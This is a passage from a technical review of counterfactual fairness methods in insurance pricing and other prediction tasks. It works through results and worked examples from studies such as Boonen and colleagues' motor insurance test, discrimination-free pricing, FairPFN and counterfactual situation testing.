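As printed, this loss doesn't guarantee that sex has no effect on the price. Suppose the first branch predicts a price 20 euros higher for women than for men. The second branch receives the flipped entry, so it can learn to add 20 euros whenever that entry is "man". The two predictions then match and the penalty is zero, but women still pay 20 euros more. Using the same branch for both records would prevent this.

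### Results

The results below are for boosted trees on the larger data set, without the two-branch network. The median effect is the women's price minus the men's, so a negative number means women pay less. The prices have no stated currency, but the car values are in euros.

| Design | Prediction error (root mean squared) | Women's average price divided by men's | Median effect |
|---|---|---|---|
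| Full model | 459.10 | 0.743 | −19.96 |
| Without sex | 462.37 | 0.892 | 1.14 |
| Orthogonal | 465.78 | 0.946 | −6.17 |
| Discrimination-free | 461.30 | 0.885 | 1.25 |
| Barycenter | 461.32 | 0.889 | 4.82 |
| Synthetic control | 462.90 | 0.886 | 0.10 |
| Ensemble | 462.71 | 0.936 | −1.04 |

Leaving out sex moves the median from about −20 euros to 1 euro and increases the prediction error by only 0.7%. The largest error in the table is 1.5% above the smallest. The results have no margins of error, so the difference between medians of 1.14 and 1.25 may be due to chance.

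Some figures don't fit the study's description. According to the text, leaving out sex pushes the ratio of average prices above 1 in this data set, but the ratio in the table is 0.892. The barycenter formula should give women and men the same distribution of prices, and therefore a ratio of 1, at least on the data used to fit it, but the table lists 0.889.

Boonen and colleagues also plotted the full distribution of leaf values. Synthetic control had the sharpest peak around zero and the narrowest tails on both data sets. The two-branch network had a median even closer to zero, but its values were more spread out than those of synthetic control with boosted trees. They therefore preferred synthetic control, which is also simpler. The comparison illustrates their warning that the median can mislead.

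The ensemble combines the orthogonal and synthetic control designs through a small neural network. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly alters and recombines candidate networks, keeping those with the best trade-offs between four goals: accuracy, similar average prices for women and men, similar prices for similar customers, and a median effect near zero. The final choice weighted the first three goals at 30% each and the median effect at 10%.

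With boosted trees, the search also kept finding a solution with very poor accuracy and almost perfect fairness scores. Boonen and colleagues conclude that it probably charges everyone the same price. With linear models, such a solution appeared only on the smaller data set. A constant price is counterfactually fair, so the near-perfect scores are correct. But it is useless for distinguishing risks, so a fairness score needs to be read alongside a measure of accuracy.

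### Why prices that ignore sex score near zero

Three designs in the table set the final price from the features alone: the one without sex, the discrimination-free one and synthetic control. Their same-features contrast is exactly zero, so the causal forest should find a median near zero for all three, and it does. Boonen and colleagues interpret the low scores as counterfactual fairness, but the scores would be just as low if the prices relied heavily on proxies.

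*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented health insurance portfolio to show how a price can rely on a proxy for sex. In the portfolio, women claim more often than men, and they make up 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. The table shows the number of claims per year of insurance.

| | Women | Men | Estimate without sex | Discrimination-free estimate |
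|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |
| Difference | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.016 |

The estimate without sex makes smoking look far more dangerous than it is for either women or men. Most smokers are women, so it charges smokers partly for being likely to be women. Write μ(x, a) for the expected claims of people with features x and sex a. The estimate without sex is then

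$$\mu(x) = \mu(x,1)\Pr(A=1 \mid X=x) + \mu(x,0)\Pr(A=0 \mid X=x).$$

The probabilities depend on x, so the features reveal something about sex. The discrimination-free formula replaces them with fixed weights, such as each sex's share of the whole portfolio:

$$h(x) = \mu(x,1)\Pr(A=1) + \mu(x,0)\Pr(A=0).$$

This reduces the difference between smokers and non-smokers from 0.053 to 0.016. The insurer has to know its customers' sex to calculate the final price, even though that price doesn't depend on sex. The insurer may also need to adjust the total, because the new prices in the example would cover only 110.77 of the 112 expected claims.

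The first estimate uses smoking as a proxy for sex and the second doesn't, but both have a same-features contrast of zero, so the median effect can't distinguish them. The corresponding medians in the motor insurance test are also close, at 1.14 and 1.25.

Synthetic control is also close to the discrimination-free design. With perfect matches, the adjusted claims of a woman and a man with the same features both have the expected value ½μ(x, 1) + ½μ(x, 0). A model trained on these claims therefore sets a discrimination-free price with equal weights for the two sexes. Neither price depends on sex at fixed features, so removing more of that dependence can't explain the lower score of 0.10.

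The small medians that remain may come from differences in age between the women and men in a leaf. The study names age as the main proxy for sex in the larger data set, but age isn't in the list of features, so the forest may have lacked a feature that the pricing models used.

### How strong the proxies are in the same data

*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) measures proxy effects directly in the larger data set. In its model, women's expected claims are about 33% lower than those of men whose other characteristics are the same. Age was the only clearly significant predictor of sex, and the odds that a customer is a woman fall by about 1% with each extra year of age.

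They split the effect of age on the price without sex into two parts. The direct part is the effect of age on expected claims. The proxy part is

$$\frac{d\Pr(A=1 \mid x)}{d\,\text{age}}\,\big[\mu(x,1) - \mu(x,0)\big].$$

Both factors are negative in these data, so their product is positive. An older customer is slightly more likely to be a man, which raises the price. This effect was much smaller than the direct effect of age, and the prices without sex were very close to the discrimination-free prices.

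The low median for the design without sex therefore happens to agree with a finding that proxies matter little in these data, but the median wouldn't have revealed strong proxies. Abootalebi and colleagues also created an artificial version of the data in which sex depended about ten times as strongly on age, and the proxy effects grew about tenfold. The prices in this version still depended only on the permitted features, so the same-features contrast remained zero.

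### The orthogonal model

Only the orthogonal design follows a standard method for counterfactual fairness. It uses residuals in the same way as Kusner and colleagues did at their third level of assumptions, but its median of −6.17 is further from zero than that of any other design except the full model.

Boonen and colleagues call this result counterintuitive. They attribute it to the forest grouping people by their original features while the prices depend on residuals, so women and men in the same leaf can have quite different residuals and prices. This mismatch explains the score but doesn't show that the prices are unfair. The rule that charged for X − 100A in the toy model had the same mismatch, and its same-features contrast was −100 euros even though no one's price would have changed with their sex.

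Whether the −6.17 indicates unfairness depends on why women's and men's features differ:

- If sex adds a fixed amount to each feature and there is no confounding or selection, a person's residuals would be the same with the other sex. The individual effects are then zero, and the score of −6.17 comes from the correction that makes the prices fair.
- If sex doesn't affect the features, and the groups differ only because of who bought the insurance, a woman would have the same features as a man. The correction would then change her price for no reason except her sex. In that case, a nonzero same-features contrast is a real counterfactual effect.
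- If sex changes the spread of a feature as well as its average, subtracting the average removes only part of the effect. The true individual effects could then be larger or smaller than the score, and differ in sign from person to person.

Subtracting each sex's average from a feature can also reveal the customer's sex if the feature has few possible values. Suppose 30% of women and 50% of men have a certain job. After subtracting these averages, the residual is 0.7 or −0.3 for a woman and 0.5 or −0.5 for a man. Because all four values are different, a boosted-tree model can infer the customer's sex from the residual and use it directly. The type of car in the larger data set could reveal sex in the same way. A linear model with this one residual could not set its prediction for each of the four values independently.

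The orthogonal design may not satisfy a law that bars insurers from using sex to set prices, because the insurer needs to know a new customer's sex to decide which average to subtract. The study nevertheless describes the design as free of gender when the insurer uses it.

Boonen and colleagues attribute the barycenter design's median of 4.82 to its adjustment of prices by rank within each sex, which can give women and men with the same features different adjustments. This difference would be a real counterfactual effect if sex didn't change the features. If it did, the auditor would have to construct the counterfactual features and run the whole pricing procedure on them, including the adjustment by rank.

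### Other causal and proxy measures

*A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) uses causal graphs to define direct and indirect discrimination in insurance. *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) measures each customer's "proxy vulnerability" as an amount of money. This is the customer's price from a model without the protected attribute minus their price from a model that controls for the attribute so that other features can't act as proxies for it.

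They applied this to about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017, with a low credit score as the protected attribute. Leaving out the credit score would give most customers a modest discount, but a minority of those with low scores could pay 15% to 30% too much. A causal forest with all the model's features would not detect this. The toolbox assumes no hidden confounding or selection bias.

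Regulators also have tests for proxies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes proxy discrimination as omitted-variable bias. If a model leaves out an attribute that affects the price, the coefficients of related features absorb some of the attribute's effect. An auditor can add the attribute and measure how much the coefficients change. The paper connects this test with the approach of Colorado's insurance regulator. A simpler test checks how well the permitted features predict the attribute, but this shows only that they could serve as proxies.

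Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, propose a measure that works for any set of prices π(X), even if the auditor doesn't know how the insurer calculated them. For two groups, it is

$$\text{PD} = \frac{\min_{c,\,v_0,\,v_1} E\big[(\pi(X) - c - v_0\,\mu(X,0) - v_1\,\mu(X,1))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(\pi(X))},$$

where the weights v₀ and v₁ can't be negative or add up to more than 1. The measure finds the closest price that combines the groups' expected costs with the same weights for everyone, and reports how much of the variation in prices this leaves unexplained. A constant price scores zero here as well.

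The researchers tested it on a motor portfolio with 41,608 claims, using ethnicity as the protected attribute. The prices without ethnicity scored 0.00277, so proxies accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in prices. But the effect was concentrated in one of the five ethnic groups, especially among drivers aged about 20. The researchers compared the score with those of deliberately distorted prices and concluded that it was substantial despite being small.

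An estimate that avoids proxies can still violate counterfactual fairness. Suppose a woman in the smoking example smokes but would not have smoked had she been a man. Her discrimination-free estimate is 0.200 claims a year, but it would have been 0.184 had she been a man. The formula lets insurers charge for the risk of smoking, even if sex affects who smokes. This is acceptable under a path-specific standard that permits the path through smoking, but not under the original standard of Kusner and colleagues.

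*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes counterfactual fairness as changing a person's attribute "while holding other factors constant". That description instead matches the hasty audit from the toy model, which would keep the woman a smoker.

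## Comparing factual and counterfactual predictions in other studies

The motor insurance test compared women with men who had similar features. Other studies construct a counterfactual record for each person, run the model on the actual and counterfactual records, and compare the two predictions. Researchers have summarised these pairs of predictions in at least five ways, which can give very different impressions of the same model.

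### Five summaries of six people

Suppose an insurer predicts the cost of each applicant's claims and refuses cover if the prediction is above 425 euros. The table shows its predictions, in euros, for three women and three men.

| Applicant | Factual prediction | Counterfactual prediction | Individual effect | Absolute gap | Decision if the applicant's sex changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 450 | 400 | +50 | 50 | Refusal becomes cover |
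| Woman 2 | 600 | 500 | +100 | 100 | Still a refusal |
| Woman 3 | 410 | 440 | −30 | 30 | Cover becomes refusal |
| Man 1 | 400 | 450 | +50 | 50 | Cover becomes refusal |
| Man 2 | 500 | 600 | +100 | 100 | Still a refusal |
| Man 3 | 440 | 410 | −30 | 30 | Refusal becomes cover |

The mean signed effect is the average of the individual effects, and the mean absolute gap is the average of their absolute values. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the mean absolute gap the "total effect". Elsewhere that term usually means a signed effect, such as the 100 euros that sex added to our customer's price under separate rates.

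For yes-or-no decisions, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* uses two switch rates from earlier work by Carreiro and colleagues. With 1 for a positive prediction and 0 for a negative one, they are

$$\text{positive switch rate} = \frac{\#\{\hat Y = 0,\ \hat Y^{\text{cf}} = 1\}}{\#\{\hat Y = 0\}}, \qquad \text{negative switch rate} = \frac{\#\{\hat Y = 1,\ \hat Y^{\text{cf}} = 0\}}{\#\{\hat Y = 1\}},$$

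where Ŷ is the factual prediction, Ŷ with the superscript "cf" is the counterfactual one, and # counts people. In the example, a positive prediction is a refusal.

| Measure | Result for the six applicants | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed effect | +40 euros | Effects in opposite directions, which partly cancel |
| Mean absolute gap | 60 euros | Which sex the model favours, and how unequal the gaps are |
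| Distribution of absolute gaps | Two each of 30, 50 and 100 euros | Which sex the model favours |
| Positive switch rate | 2 of 2 (100%) | Changes that don't cross the limit |
| Negative switch rate | 2 of 4 (50%) | Changes that don't cross the limit |
| Overlaid distributions | Identical | Who receives which prediction |

Overlaid distributions show the factual and counterfactual predictions as two curves on one plot. In this example, both sets contain the same six numbers, so the curves coincide and the model looks fair, although sex changes everyone's prediction. Plotting women and men separately helps, because it shows that the women's predictions are generally higher as women (410, 450 and 600 euros) than as men (400, 440 and 500 euros). But this plot also suggests that being a woman raises all three predictions, when it lowers one of them from 440 to 410 euros.

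Switch rates also need to be calculated separately for each direction of change. The positive switch rate of 100% combines a man the insurer would refuse if he were a woman with a woman it would refuse if she were a man. Neither rate reflects the two largest gaps, because the insurer refuses those applicants either way.

### Law school grades

In the first experiment on counterfactual fairness, in 2017, Kusner and colleagues overlaid the distributions of factual and counterfactual predictions. On their law school data, the two fair predictors had errors about 5% to 6% higher than the model that used all features.

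They also tested two ordinary models for unfairness, one with all features and one without race and sex. They assumed their own causal model was true, drew factual and counterfactual records from it, and plotted the predicted grades. For the model with all features, the factual and counterfactual curves differed for every change except a change of sex. Leaving out race and sex brought the curves closer together without making them coincide. The paper shows the curves but doesn't measure the distance between them.

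Sex made little difference because it had little influence in the assumed causal model. Its fitted weight on earlier grades was 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and its weight on the entrance test was 1.1 for both. Changing sex therefore shifts every student's expected earlier grades by 0.13. The curves can't overlap because large effects in opposite directions cancel out, but only because the equations don't allow sex to help some students and harm others.

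### Hospital patients

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, applied counterfactual fairness to predictions for 129,633 adults admitted to hospital. On the night of admission, their models predicted whether a patient would stay at least seven days (20% did) and whether they would die in hospital (2.3% did). The models used up to 368,117 yes-or-no features, such as past diagnoses and prescriptions.

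Their criterion requires equal predictions only if the patient's outcome would be the same in either group. Like principal counterfactual fairness, it allows the prediction to differ when the attribute changes the outcome. They chose it because a wrong prediction in either direction can harm a patient. If the predicted risk is too low, doctors may miss a disease, and if it is too high, they may give unnecessary treatment.

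A variational autoencoder generated the counterfactual records and outcomes. Training penalised errors on the actual records, errors on the generated ones, and differences between a patient's factual and counterfactual predictions when the two outcomes agreed. The table shows the results for race and ethnicity. The accuracy figure is the probability that the model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. The gap is the average squared difference between the two predictions on a log-odds scale, counting only pairs with the same outcome.

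| Model | Long stay: accuracy | Long stay: gap | Death: accuracy | Death: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, using race | 0.851 | Not reported | 0.893 | Not reported |
| Trained on both sets of records, no gap penalty | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
| Strongest gap penalty | 0.843 | 0.00002 | 0.800 | 0.000001 |

When predicting long stays, closing the gap did not reduce accuracy beyond the small loss from the new training method, but the gap penalty lowered accuracy by a further 0.059 when predicting deaths.

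Pfohl and colleagues also plotted the mean signed difference for each pair of groups. Without the gap penalty, changing a Black patient's race to any other group lowered, on average, the predicted probability of a long stay, and changing other patients' race to Black raised it. A moderate penalty removed most of these differences.

All these gaps come from the autoencoder's counterfactuals. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the autoencoder may differ arbitrarily from the real process and still reproduce the recorded data, so a model that passes their test could be unfair in reality. Their racial groups also include "unknown", which has a death rate of 7.2%. Changing a patient's race to "unknown" changes the hospital's record, which is hard to interpret as a counterfactual about the patient.

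### Average effects and the largest gaps

Both studies needed an assumed causal graph to make fair predictions. Robertson and colleagues designed FairPFN to avoid this by training it on a large number of artificial causal models:

1. Generate a random neural network that serves as a structural causal model, with the protected attribute among its inputs.
2. Use it to produce a data set in which the attribute can affect the features and the outcome.
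3. Cut the attribute's outgoing connections and produce the outcomes again.
4. Train FairPFN to predict the outcomes from step 3, using only the data from step 2.

Training covered about 1.5 million such models and took about three days on one graphics card. A user then gives FairPFN a real data set and states which column is the protected attribute. FairPFN makes predictions without further training or a causal graph.

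Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on 600 data sets they had generated themselves, 100 for each of six causal structures, so they knew the true counterfactuals. On 40% of the data sets, no competing method beat FairPFN on both fairness and accuracy, although some competitors used causal information that FairPFN didn't have. The average effect of the protected attribute on the predicted probability stayed within about 0.2 of zero, and the largest deviations came mainly from data sets with fewer than 250 records. In all six structures, as in the training data, nothing causes the protected attribute. When the researchers broke this assumption, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier and left the attribute's effect in place.

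The paper also used two real data sets, on law school applicants and on incomes in the 1994 US census, with race as the protected attribute. FairPFN's average effect was below 0.01 on both. It had the lowest median and the lowest maximum absolute gap among the methods without causal information. The paper plots the medians but doesn't give their values.

The maximum gap between factual and counterfactual predictions was below 0.05 for the law school data. For the census data, the paper's main text gives a maximum below 0.2, but a caption in the appendix gives 0.75, with a mean gap of 0.01. If 0.75 is right, changing one person's race changes their predicted probability of a high income by 75 percentage points, even though the average effect in the model is less than one point. Neither the mean nor the median gap would reveal such a case.

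FairPFN makes predictions without a causal graph, but testing its fairness on the real data requires "true" counterfactuals, which come from graphs that the researchers assumed and fitted with a software library. Their law school graph differs from Kusner and colleagues' model by adding arrows from earlier grades to the entrance test and from the test to first-year grades. The small gaps between factual and counterfactual predictions therefore show that FairPFN's predictions agree with these particular graphs. FairPFN also removes the effect of only one attribute, and on the law school data its predictions were more strongly correlated with sex than those of the ordinary model.

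One competing method, which aims for equal treatment of groups, had absolute gaps about as large as those of random guessing. Absolute gaps can be large even when predictions don't depend on race. Two random guesses for the same person usually differ, yet random guessing satisfies the formal definition of counterfactual fairness, which compares distributions. The competing method chooses at random among several classifiers, so some of its gaps may have nothing to do with race. For models with a random component, an auditor should compare each person's average predictions or predicted probabilities.

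### Switch rates for reoffending and income

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* reports both switch rates for three classifiers trained on the COMPAS data without race as an input. The earlier discussion of assumptions about causal graphs describes the first column of figures. The second column shows the switch rates when Black defendants' race is changed to white.

| Classifier | White to Black: "won't reoffend" becomes "will" | Black to white: "will reoffend" becomes "won't" |
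|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| Boosted trees | 28.8% | 28.2% |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 39.1% |

Logistic regression looks fairest of the three in the first column and least fair in the second, so the conclusion of an auditor who reported only one rate would depend on which one they chose. The two rates also have different denominators. A 10% rate among 900 negative predictions affects 90 people, while a 50% rate among 100 positive predictions affects 50.

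The same study audited classifiers that predict from 48,842 census records, without using sex, whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. When the graph-finding algorithm had no restrictions, the audit suggested little unfairness, but with wide intervals. When age, sex, race and native country had to come before the other features, the audit indicated with much more certainty that the same classifiers were unfair to women.

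### Comparing a person's neighbours

A court may want evidence that a decision against one person belongs to a pattern, which a single pair of predictions can't provide. Situation testing looks for a pattern among similar people. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, an investigator finds women and men with finances close to hers and compares their refusal rates. This holds her finances fixed, like the same-features contrast. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, choose a different group of men:

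1. Construct the woman's counterfactual record as a man.
2. Find the k women whose records are closest to her actual record.
3. Find the k men whose records are closest to her counterfactual record.
4. Subtract the men's refusal rate from the women's.

In their example, a woman earns 35,000 dollars a year and has about 7,000 dollars in the bank. As a man she would earn 50,796 dollars and have 13,852 dollars, so her refusal rate is compared with that of better-paid men. With p₁ for the women's refusal rate and p₀ for the men's, a lower 95% confidence limit for the difference is

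$$p_1 - p_0 - 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{k}}.$$

They tested the method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. Being a woman reduced an applicant's salary and savings, and the bank lent to anyone whose salary plus five times their savings exceeded 225,000 dollars. The table shows how many women each method identified as possible victims of discrimination.

| Method | 15 neighbours per group | 250 neighbours per group |
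|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 | 204 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 534 |
| Counterfactual fairness (refused as a woman, accepted as a man) | 376 | 376 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, including each woman's own two decisions | 420 | 557 |

The bank's rule doesn't use sex, so a woman and a man with identical finances get the same decision. The 55 cases from situation testing must therefore come from imperfect matches. In those cases, the women earned 94,372 dollars on average and the men 96,182. With 250 neighbours, the matches are worse and the number of cases rises to 204. Larger groups make the counterfactual version less precise for the same reason.

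With 15 neighbours, the last method identified all 376 women whose own loan decision depended on their sex, and 44 others. Alvarez and Ruggieri argue from such cases that a model can be counterfactually fair and still discriminate. For example, the bank might refuse both a woman and her male counterfactual, but his finances may be so close to the limit that most men like him get a loan. This is useful evidence about how the bank treats people like her, but it doesn't show that the bank's decision about her would have been different. Some of the 44 extra cases are also very weak. For one woman, the bank refused one of the 16 women in her group and none of the 16 men.

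The confidence limit has a similar problem. In another woman's comparison, the bank refused all 16 women, including her, and 15 of the 16 men. The difference is 0.06 with a lower limit of −0.04, so it isn't statistically significant. But the one man the bank accepted was her own counterfactual, so the bank's decision about her did depend on her sex. The limit reflects the pattern among her neighbours and leaves out any uncertainty about her counterfactual record. Alvarez and Ruggieri could ignore that uncertainty here because they had written the equations that produced the data.

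### Averaging the two predictions

A pair of predictions can also be used to correct an unfair model. One of the methods that Robertson and colleagues compared with FairPFN averages each person's factual and counterfactual predictions. On the artificial data, this averaging method had lower errors than a predictor that used only variables unaffected by the attribute.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a weighted version of this average is the most accurate fair prediction possible. The weights are the two groups' shares of the population:

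$$\hat Y_{\text{fair}} = \Pr(A=1)\, f(X(1), 1) + \Pr(A=0)\, f(X(0), 0).$$

Under the insurer's separate rates for women and men, our customer's prediction was 500 euros as a woman and 400 as a man. If 60% of customers are women, her corrected prediction is 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 400 = 460 euros. A man with the same background variables has the same two predictions, so he also gets 460 euros. The weight for each sex must be the same for every customer, whichever prediction is factual. If the insurer instead gave each customer's factual prediction a weight of 0.6 and the counterfactual one 0.4, she would still get 460 euros, but he would get 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 500 = 440.

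With the true counterfactual features, this average is counterfactually fair for any prediction rule f. For it to be the most accurate fair prediction as well, three further conditions must hold:

- The background variables are independent of the attribute.
- The features and the attribute together determine the background variables exactly (invertibility).
- The original rule f is the best possible predictor of the outcome.

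The proof considers everyone with the same background variables as our customer. Because these variables are independent of sex, 60% of this group are women, with an expected cost of 500 euros, and 40% are men, with an expected cost of 400. Fairness requires one prediction c for all of them. The extra squared error compared with the original rule is

$$0.6\,(500 - c)^2 + 0.4\,(400 - c)^2,$$

which is smallest at the weighted average, c = 460.

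At that value, the extra error is 0.6 × 40² + 0.4 × 60² = 2,400. Zhou and colleagues' general formula for the cost of perfect fairness is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)\; E\Big[\big(E[Y \mid U, A=1] - E[Y \mid U, A=0]\big)^2\Big],$$

and it gives the same answer if everyone has a gap of 100 euros: 0.6 × 0.4 × 100² = 2,400. If the insurer's typical error was 450 euros before the correction, it rises to about 453. Under the same conditions, no perfectly fair method can have a lower cost. For yes-or-no outcomes and the usual training loss, the cost is the amount of information that the attribute still gives about the outcome once the background variables are known.

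Counterfactual fairness does not reduce accuracy if the protected attribute has no effect on the expected outcome. When the attribute does have an effect, the loss of accuracy is the same whether or not the effect comes from prejudice.

*CAFP* (2026) changes only the protected attribute and averages the resulting predictions with equal weights. This needs no causal model but corrects only the direct effect. For our customer, who drives 500 kilometres, the rates for women and men give 500 and 450 euros, an average of 475. As a man she would drive 400 kilometres, for which the rates give 440 and 400 euros, an average of 420. Her sex still changes the prediction by 55 euros, compared with 100 before the correction. The method removes the attribute's whole effect only if the attribute doesn't affect the other features. In Robertson and colleagues' artificial data with only a direct effect, this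 averaging gave almost the same predictions as averaging over the true counterfactuals.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* summarises another approach, which averages a person's factual and counterfactual features and makes a single prediction from the result. This is also fair, because a person and their counterfactual have the same average features, but it can discard information that would make the prediction more accurate.

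The rank-averaging correction of Generali Lince and colleagues allows for features that depend partly on chance. They prove that its extra error is at most the unfairness, as they measure it, of the best unconstrained predictor.

### Averaging with estimated counterfactuals

In practice, the average uses counterfactual features that someone has estimated. Zhou and colleagues prove that the remaining mean absolute gap is at most

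$$L \times \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the largest error in anyone's counterfactual features and L is the most that the prediction can change per unit of change in the features. The insurer's steepest rate is 0.60 euros per kilometre. If no counterfactual distance is wrong by more than 50 kilometres, the remaining gap is at most 0.60 × 50 = 30 euros.

Suppose the insurer assumes that being a woman adds 50 kilometres when it really adds 100. It then estimates that our customer would drive 450 kilometres as a man, which costs 425 euros at the men's rate. Her corrected prediction is therefore 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 425 = 470 euros. The man she would have been drives 400 kilometres. The insurer estimates that he would drive 450 as a woman, which costs 470 euros at the women's rate, so his corrected prediction is 0.6 × 470 + 0.4 × 400 = 442 euros. The two corrected predictions still differ by 28 euros,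 which is just within the bound.

The extra squared error is now about 1,250, roughly half of what perfect fairness would add. An incomplete correction looks more accurate because it keeps the predictions closer to the original ones. An insurer that chose between causal assumptions by comparing the accuracy of the corrected predictions would therefore tend to choose assumptions that removed too little of the effect.

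The bound has two practical limitations. Nobody can measure ε without knowing the true counterfactuals. A yes-or-no decision also has no finite L, because an arbitrarily small change in a feature can move a person across the threshold. If the insurer refused cover above 450 euros, it would refuse our customer at 470 euros and accept her counterfactual at 442.

Zhou and colleagues tested the average on simulated data that met all their conditions. In one of the four tests, the feature was A + U and the outcome was the feature plus U plus noise with a variance of 1, so the attribute added 1 to everyone's expected outcome. If the two groups are equally large, counterfactual fairness raises the lowest possible squared error from 1 to 1.25, according to their formula. The paper shows the measured results only in plots, without error bars. With the true counterfactuals, the average and two competing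 methods all had a mean absolute gap of zero, and the average had the smallest error of the three.

The average also did best when the researchers added purely random errors to the counterfactuals. When they added a fixed bias of 0.001 instead, both competitors were fairer, although the average was still more accurate. One competitor predicts from the background variable alone, and a fixed error in that variable is the same for a person and their counterfactual, so it creates no gap between their predictions. As the random errors grew, the average again became fairer than both.

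A model may also predict poorly for constructed records that look unlike its training data. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by adding each person's counterfactual record to the training data with the same outcome as the actual record. They tested this version on simulated law students, with sex as the protected attribute. A network trained on real records generated the students, so the researchers knew each student's true counterfactual but could hide it from the methods. The new version had smaller gaps and errors than the two competitors, and a similar test on simulated census records gave a similar result. The researchers say their method needs further auditing before anyone uses it for real decisions, because they could check its fairness only on simulated people.
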